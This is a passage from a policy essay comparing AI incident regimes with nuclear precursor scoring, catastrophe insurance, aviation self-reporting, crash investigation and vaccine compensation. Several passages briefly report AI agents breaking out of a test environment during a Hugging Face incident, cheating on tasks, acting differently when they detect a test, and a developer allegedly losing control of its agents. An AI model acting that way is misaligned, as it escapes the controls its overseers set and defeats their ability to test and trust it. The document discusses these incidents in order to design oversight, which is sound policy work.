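The commission treats an event as a precursor if its score is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if its score is at least one in 1,000. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the cooling water. The lining held and nobody was hurt, but the commission's analysts scored the event at about six in 1,000.

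Analysts can also add up the scores. If 100 years of reactor operation produce ten events with an average score of one in 1,000, the total is a hundredth of an accident, or one accident per 10,000 reactor-years. This gives a rough accident rate without waiting for accidents, provided the estimates for the remaining safeguards are good.

Nobody can yet score the Hugging Face break-in with similar confidence. An analyst would have to estimate the chance that the agents would go on to do something far worse, that no person would notice in time, and that every other defence would fail. Engineers have long records of how often emergency generators fail to start, but no comparable record of how often an agent stops itself. If the chance of far worse behaviour could be anything from one in ten to one in 10,000, that estimate alone makes the score uncertain by a factor of 1,000.

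Researchers can run an AI agent again after an incident, which is an advantage over reactors. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether an agent would have been willing to take more severe actions in different circumstances. A developer could place the same model in hundreds of simulated versions of the incident, make cheating more destructive in some of them, and count how often the model still cheated. The count's reliability would depend on how realistic the simulations were, because a model may act differently when it detects a test. Even a rough score would let a developer rank its near misses by the harm they might have caused instead of the harm they did.

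### Can actuaries handle tails?

Insurers do more than average past claims to estimate disaster losses. After Hurricane Andrew bankrupted several insurers in 1992, the industry came to rely on catastrophe models. A modeller simulates thousands of possible years of storms, runs each storm across a map of insured buildings, estimates the damage based on wind speed and how the buildings are constructed, and applies the policy limits. Sorting the simulated years by cost shows how large a loss the insurer should expect once in 100 or 250 years.

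Regulators also make insurers hold capital for bad years, though not for the very rarest.

Trout's best evidence that insurers can price rare disasters comes from nuclear power. A 1981 study inferred from American insurers' premiums that they expected about one serious accident per 400 reactor-years. The latest government-commissioned report at the time had estimated one per 20,000. A 1992 review of actual events found that the insurers' estimate was closer.

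The insurers may have benefited from hindsight, since the 1981 study came two years after Three Mile Island. American reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another meltdown, whereas the insurers' rate of one per 400 reactor-years would imply about ten. Plants became safer after 1979, which explains at least some of the difference. The insurers' figure would still have been a poor forecast, though they deserve credit for doubting the official one.

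Insurers have done much worse with dangers they overlooked. Before September 2001 they typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport then rose more than 275-fold. During the Covid-19 pandemic, life insurers coped fairly well because they already modelled epidemics, but business-interruption insurers took heavy losses, partly because they hadn't foreseen long lockdowns. Trout concludes that insurers can price a recognised danger reasonably well even when unsure of the odds, so looking for unrecognised ones is especially valuable.

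Insurers now recognise AI catastrophe as a danger. Laux and colleagues, for example, sort possible AI losses into six families, from bad information to the failure of a shared model. But modellers have much less information about AI catastrophes than about hurricanes, for which they have more than a century of storms to learn from and know where the insured buildings are. They have no record of a foundation model failing across thousands of firms, and they often don't know what those firms use it for.

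Cyber modelling is the closest test of whether these tools can work for AI, and the results so far are mixed. Two of the studies that Trout compares estimate the insured losses from an American cyber catastrophe at $23.8 billion and $30 billion. The similarity is encouraging, but modellers who share assumptions can agree and still be wrong. Johansmeyer, who interviewed five people with experience of the modelling firms, notes that two of the three largest firms are known to disagree about the risk. He also found no credible academic study of how well the models work.

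Scenarios are more useful for AI at present. An insurer can calculate what it would owe if a particular model failed, as Gen Re does, without estimating how likely the failure is. The calculation can stop the insurer from promising more than it can pay, but it doesn't make the failure less likely. It also counts only insured losses. If someone used an AI system to start an epidemic, most of the deaths would never lead to liability claims.

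### Who should carry the tail?

Governments have stepped in before when insurers would not cover a catastrophe. Their schemes differ in who pays and in how much reason they give anyone to prevent the disaster:

| Approach | Who pays first | Who pays after that | Pressure to prevent the disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson Act, US nuclear power, 1957 | The plant's insurers | All reactor operators, up to a cap | Strong, because operators share the bill |
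| Pool Re, UK terrorism, 1993 | Insurers | A shared fund, then the Treasury | Modest |
| Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, US, 2002 | Insurers | Mostly the federal government | Weak, because the government's cover is free in advance |
| Trout's proposal for AI | An insurer owned by the developers | The developer, until its money runs out | Possibly strong, if the insurer is strict |
| Precaution | The developer, through delay or extra safeguards | Victims, if precaution fails | Direct |

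Utilities were reluctant to build reactors without affordable insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act, operators must buy private cover for each plant, now about $500 million. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country contributes, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The industry's liability stops there, and Congress decides whether to do more. Because operators would pay for one another's accidents, they have a reason to care about one another's safety. The insurers' joint pool also inspects plants and charges more for those with poor ratings.

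CSIS proposes a similar structure for AI, with about $500 million of private cover, an industry pool in the low tens of billions, and the federal government covering losses above both. It wants Congress to prepare the scheme but wait for better loss data before setting its terms. As CSIS acknowledges, there are only about a hundred American reactors, all at known sites, while businesses have built AI into millions of processes. The small number of leading developers is another difficulty. A $20 billion pool would require about $210 million from each of 95 reactors, but $4 billion from each of five AI developers. The developers would owe this money just after a disaster that might have ruined one of them and driven away the others' customers.

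The terrorism schemes mainly keep insurance available. British insurers set up Pool Re with the government after IRA bombs in London drove reinsurers out of the market. Insurers pay into a shared fund, and the Treasury covers claims if the fund runs out. In the American scheme, an insurer with $1 billion of relevant premiums would pay the first $200 million of a $1.2 billion loss and a fifth of the rest, or $400 million in total. The government would pay the other $800 million. It charges nothing in advance but later recovers some of the money through surcharges on policyholders.

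CSIS cites a warning from an industry report led by the insurer AIUC that the American terrorism insurance scheme works as a subsidy and has created moral hazard. That may be tolerable for terrorism, because an office landlord can do little to stop a bomber. An AI developer has far more control over what its models do, so free cover would weaken a much more useful incentive to prevent harm.

Any AI scheme would also need a clear definition of a catastrophe and someone with authority to declare one. Without these, CSIS warns, lawyers could spend years arguing, as they did over NotPetya. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, raises the more basic question of why taxpayers should back a private technology whose public benefits are less clear than those of vaccines or renewable energy. Tran also points out that AI harm crosses borders. An American fund could leave victims elsewhere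 with nothing.

Trout's compulsory mutual would make developers pay in advance for rare catastrophes. A few leading companies would have to buy perhaps $2 billion or more of cover for specific catastrophes, and insurers could not exclude infrastructure failures or chemical, biological and nuclear harm. Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover at an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, but the market would probably fail much beyond $500 million. Trout therefore wants the government to encourage developers to form the mutual, and to threaten them with a more expensive pool run by the insurance industry if they don't.

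At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. Trout thinks the major developers could afford the premiums, and a bill of that size would get an executive's attention. But the mutual would pay for only a fifth of a $10 billion catastrophe, and a judgment-proof developer could still ignore much of the rest. With so few members, the mutual would hardly spread the risk either. Its main value would come from employing specialists to look for potential disasters, and from being able to refuse cover to a developer that ignored their warnings.

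These schemes all rely on money to make up for the harm, but money can't compensate the dead. Ewald, the historian of French accident insurance, later considered what happens when calculating risk is no longer enough, in *The return of Descartes's malicious demon* (2002). He argues that people once described every kind of insecurity in the language of risk, with scientific experts to support them. Uncertainty has since returned, and people consult science "less for the knowledge it offers than for the doubt it insinuates". To find out which of his beliefs he could still trust, Descartes had imagined a demon powerful enough to deceive him about everything. Precaution similarly requires people to take seriously a danger that nobody has proved.

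The best-known version of the precautionary principle comes from the United Nations' Rio Declaration of 1992. Under it, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. A regulator that followed this principle could restrict an AI system without first calculating the odds of disaster. OpenAI's two-week pause was a small precaution of this kind.

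The problem with precaution is that people can suspect almost anything of being dangerous. Caution can also harm people, such as patients who die waiting for a drug that a delayed model would have helped to find. Ewald expects precaution to change the form of insurance rather than replace it.

Near misses could make precaution less arbitrary. A regulator could announce in advance that testing must stop after any event above a certain precursor score until the developer has found and fixed the cause. Like Weil's punitive damages, this rule would give developers a reason to hide near misses, so outsiders would need to do the scoring. The rule would also not cover a danger that gave no warning. Someone would still have to decide how much useful technology to delay because of that danger, with no loss record, insurance premium or precursor score to guide the decision.

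## Which arrangements keep both the rate and the individual case?

A developer that expects to be punished for a near miss has a reason to hide it. Since the 1970s, American aviation has dealt with this problem by giving limited protection to people who report their own mistakes. A separate agency investigates crashes, and victims can still sue. The American vaccine programme pays injured people from a fund, whether or not anyone was at fault. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would borrow parts of these systems for AI.

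### Pilots who report themselves

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its way into Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about when to descend. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme the following spring. Pilots distrusted it because the FAA could also fine them, so in 1976 the agency handed the reports to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. The number of reports rose about tenfold. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes an earlier FAA scheme for reporting near misses, which collapsed after the agency withdrew its promise of immunity.

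The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current rules. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude, for example, sends NASA a report. NASA's staff pass any reports of crimes or accidents to the authorities with the names attached. They remove the names from all other reports and send the pilot a receipt. The FAA promises not to ask for those other reports or use them to punish anyone.

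If the FAA learns of the mistake another way, such as from radar, it can still record a violation. But it won't fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the mistake was inadvertent, the pilot reported it within ten days, and the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or incidents that show a pilot is unqualified.

Eisenbraun gives an example of what the reports can achieve. On a moonless night, a controller near Las Vegas cleared a pilot to descend to 3,500 feet. The pilot had to ask at least three times before learning that the minimum safe altitude there was 4,800 feet. NASA had already received a similar report, so it alerted the FAA, which changed its procedures before anyone was hurt.

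Because people choose whether to file these reports, aviation gets its accident rates from compulsory accident reports and records of flying hours instead.

### Why crash investigators work separately

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but doesn't regulate airlines, so it can criticise the Federal Aviation Administration without criticising its own decisions. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that when operators, regulators and investigators aren't separate, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

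Federal law also bars the use of any part of a board report in a civil suit for damages (OpenJurist, *49 USC 1154*). Litigants may still use the factual reports of the board's investigators, under a board rule quoted by Alan Armstrong Law. A bereaved family can therefore use the finding that a part cracked, but has to prove for itself that the manufacturer was at fault.

The separation is incomplete. AOPA's *The Impact of NTSB Reports in Civil Litigation* points out that manufacturers take part in investigations, while pilots and their families rarely can. Investigators need the manufacturers' expertise, but families may sue those same manufacturers.

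Independence also means that the regulator can ignore the board. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Claims Journal's *'Systemic' Flaws Led to Fatal Midair Crash Near Washington* (2026) reports that the board found thousands of earlier occasions when helicopters and airliners had come too close there. After a near miss there in 2013, a working group had advised the FAA to move or remove the helicopter route, and the FAA had declined. The NTSB named the FAA's failure to review its data and act on recommendations as part of the probable cause. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) also lists weaknesses in the FAA's safety culture.

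The board can establish a cause but can't make anyone admit fault. The victims' families kept their right to sue, and in December 2025 the federal government admitted, in answer to one of their lawsuits, that it had breached its duty of care.

### Paying for vaccine injuries

Vaccine regulators also count harm and investigate patterns. Doctors and manufacturers report suspected injuries to a national database, and researchers compare the health records of vaccinated and unvaccinated people to estimate rates. In 1999 this work linked a new rotavirus vaccine to a bowel obstruction in roughly one in 10,000 infants, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine.

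A separate programme pays people injured by vaccines that remain in use. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) explains that Congress created the programme in 1986 because it feared lawsuits would cause vaccine shortages. An injured person files a claim against the government, and a court official called a special master decides it. If the injury appears on an official table and began within the listed time, the special master presumes that the vaccine caused it. Otherwise the claimant has to show that the vaccine was the more likely cause. Neither route requires proof of fault. A tax of $0.75 on each dose pays for the awards.

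HRSA, the health agency that helps run the programme, reports in *Data & Statistics* (2026) that people had filed 30,096 claims by August 2026. Of those decided, 13,310 had succeeded and 13,360 had failed. HRSA says the programme compensated about one person per million doses distributed between 2006 and 2024, but its own figures (11,050 people and 5.65 billion doses) give almost two.

The programme spends much less on lawyers than ordinary litigation does. Injured people have received about 89 cents of every dollar the fund has paid out, compared with RAND's estimate of 42 cents for asbestos lawsuits. The 89 cents doesn't count the cost of the court and government staff. The share is also falling, and was 69 cents in 2025.

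A decision takes two to three years on average. The law allows only eight special masters, and more than 3,400 claims were waiting in September 2025. About 60% of the compensation comes from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury, so many people get money without an explanation of what caused their injury.

Critics complain that the programme shields manufacturers. Someone seeking more than $1,000 generally has to go through it before suing the company. A claimant who rejects the award can then sue, but the law bars most claims over unavoidable side effects. The tax also gives manufacturers no reason to make vaccines safer, because a company whose vaccine injures twice as many people pays the same $0.75, so that pressure has to come from regulators. Congress's fear of shortages is a reasonable defence for vaccines, which also protect people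 who don't take them, but few chatbots have such a strong claim to special treatment.

Removing the need to prove fault doesn't guarantee payment, either. Claims over Covid-19 vaccines go to a different programme, where officials decide and claimants can't appeal to a court. By June 2026 it had paid 90 of the 8,004 claims it had decided, or about 1%, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). Some claimants had not sent the required medical records, and the claims may have been weaker on average, but the difference between the two programmes' payment rates is very large.

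| | Aviation | Vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others | Doctors, manufacturers and patients |
| Protection for reporting | Anonymity, and usually no penalty for an inadvertent violation | Confidentiality for patients |
| Who investigates | The NTSB | Government scientists study patterns; special masters decide claims |
| Who pays victims | Whoever is legally liable, or its insurer | A fund paid for by a tax on doses |
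| What remains punishable | Crimes, deliberate violations, and conduct that causes an accident | Fraud and hiding safety information from regulators |

### Proposals for AI

CSIS proposes that NIST, the American standards agency, run an AI incident database with two tracks. Companies would report routine failures voluntarily, and NIST would remove their names and offer a "safe harbor" for reporting. Reporting would be mandatory for severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure, and Congress would protect those reports from lawsuits and freedom-of-information requests.

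The voluntary track probably needs a new law, although CSIS says it doesn't. NIST is not a regulator, so it has no fines to waive, as the FAA does. It also can't stop a state attorney general from suing a company, or a court from demanding the company's own copy of a report. CSIS's argument that attackers can learn little from AI incidents holds for a chatbot that invents a billing code, but not for a log showing how agents broke out of a test.

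Other proposals focus more on who investigates and what gets recorded. *Beyond Training* describes work by Chatzipanagiotis, who wants the EU to separate AI incident reports from liability and create independent investigators. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) calls for precise incident criteria that include near misses. Aviation already has such criteria. For example, an operator must report an engine that throws out debris anywhere except through the exhaust, even if nobody is hurt.

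*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites European aviation rules as proof that people can be required to report and still be treated leniently when they do. To protect privacy, it would replace written accounts with broad categories. But a category such as "altitude problem" would have left out what made the Las Vegas report useful. A better compromise would be to keep the full account confidential and publish only the categories.

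Trout and colleagues propose that insurers pool their records of AI claims. They cite a project in which American anaesthetists used insurers' malpractice claims to develop safety measures, which also lowered premiums. That project studied closed cases, so sharing the details could no longer affect the outcome of a claim. But an AI developer may have replaced its model several times before a case closes.

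CSIS also wants governments to license "independent verification organisations", private bodies that check AI systems against safety standards. Connecticut passed a law in June 2026 allowing up to five of them in a voluntary pilot from July 2027. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress would require the largest developers to hire one within a year and undergo a check every six months. (The nonprofit Fathom developed the idea and funded CSIS's paper.)

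Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks did with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that governments would license the verifiers and that the state bills ban their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. These rules help, but a verifier would still lose business by being strict. A regulator could remove this incentive to be lenient by assigning verifiers to developers.

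### One wrong prescription

Suppose a country combined these ideas into a two-track database, an independent investigator and a compensation fund. Pharmacies there use an AI agent to prepare repeat prescriptions, and its developer releases a new version. Patients usually take methotrexate, an arthritis drug, once a week, and taking it daily can kill them. A pharmacist notices that the agent has written "daily" on a label and corrects it. At another pharmacy nobody notices the same mistake, and a patient spends three weeks in hospital and suffers $300,000 of harm.

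The pharmacist files a voluntary report. The database staff remove her name but keep the drug, the date and the version of the agent. The other pharmacy has to report the injury within 72 hours. Analysts then combine all such reports with the number of methotrexate prescriptions that each version prepared:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Methotrexate prescriptions | 400,000 | 300,000 |
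| Reported "daily" errors | 2 | 12 |
| Reported rate | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 25,000 |

The reported rate is eight times higher. Chance is unlikely to explain this, but pharmacists may have started checking more carefully after hearing about the injury. So the analysts search all 700,000 records for daily doses and find that the increase is real.

The investigators run both versions on the same prescriptions and find that the new one misreads an abbreviation. They learn that the developer had caught the error in its own tests and that a manager released the update anyway. They publish the cause and recommend that the software block daily doses of methotrexate until a pharmacist approves them.

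The fund pays the patient $120,000 for hospital bills and lost wages without waiting for proof of fault. She can still sue for the other $180,000, using the agent's logs and the investigators' factual findings but not the pharmacist's confidential report.

A levy on prescriptions pays for the fund. If a quarter of the errors cause an injury, and each injury costs the fund $120,000, the average error costs it $30,000. Covering this would take 15 cents per prescription at the old error rate and $1.20 at the new one. Unlike a flat tax such as the one on vaccines, a levy that rose and fell with the error rate would give the developer a reason to fix the fault.

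The pharmacist faces no penalty. The regulator fines the developer for releasing a version it knew was faulty. If the developer had discovered the fault only after release and reported it at once, the regulator could have waived the fine, but the patient would still have had her claim.

Most AI incidents would be harder to handle. Prescriptions are easy to count, but a general chatbot has no agreed unit of exposure for calculating a rate. Investigators could compare the two versions only because the developer had kept the old one. Future investigators would need a law requiring developers to preserve old models and logs, as flight recorders preserve data from airliners.

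Qualified investigators are also scarce, and METR relied on AI tools to study the Hugging Face break-in. A new agency would probably depend on the developers' engineers, as the NTSB depends on manufacturers, so it should give victims' representatives a formal role too.

### When a report becomes a shield

The main objection to protecting reports is that the protection can extend to the conduct they describe, as it did in aviation. From 1976 to 1979 a single report protected everyone involved in an incident, so a controller's report about a pilot's mistake also saved the pilot from punishment. Langhorne Bond, who ran the FAA, said that "freedom from self-incrimination is one thing and freedom from accountability is quite another". Eisenbraun records the FAA's complaint that it had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while immunity had blocked another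 116. At least one airline gave its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have broken a rule.

The FAA had caused part of the problem. Congressman John Burton found that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the agency didn't check with NASA within the 45 days allowed. Bond wanted to abolish the waiver, but pilots and controllers protested, and the FAA narrowed it instead. Since 1979 the waiver has protected only the person who files the report, and has removed the penalty but left the violation on record.

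Narrower protection did not stop people from reporting. NASA received a little over 5,000 reports a year in the 1970s and now receives tens of thousands, according to CSIS. Air traffic has also grown, but the figures suggest people will report their mistakes even without complete immunity.

Some of the AI proposals would protect companies much more broadly. Under a bill still in committee in Ohio in August 2026, courts would presume that a developer with a verified system was not liable for the kinds of harm the verifier had checked. Proof of carelessness would not overcome this presumption. A victim would need clear and convincing evidence that the developer had engaged in intentional misconduct, lied to the verifier, or concealed a risk discovered later. In aviation, a pilot's report can lift a government penalty but doesn't take away a passenger's claim. Connecticut's law is more cautious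 than Ohio's bill, because it lets a court treat verification as evidence and weigh it against other evidence.

AI developers also differ from pilots in that the company reporting a failure is often the one the victims would sue. Lawmakers could give individual engineers generous protection and companies much less. The FAA already has a separate programme for airlines, which can avoid a fine if they disclose a violation before the agency discovers it and then fix the cause.

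A limit on repeat use matters even more for companies. If each of the 80 or more times OpenAI allegedly lost control of its agents had been a violation, a rule like the FAA's would have waived the penalty for at most one in five years.
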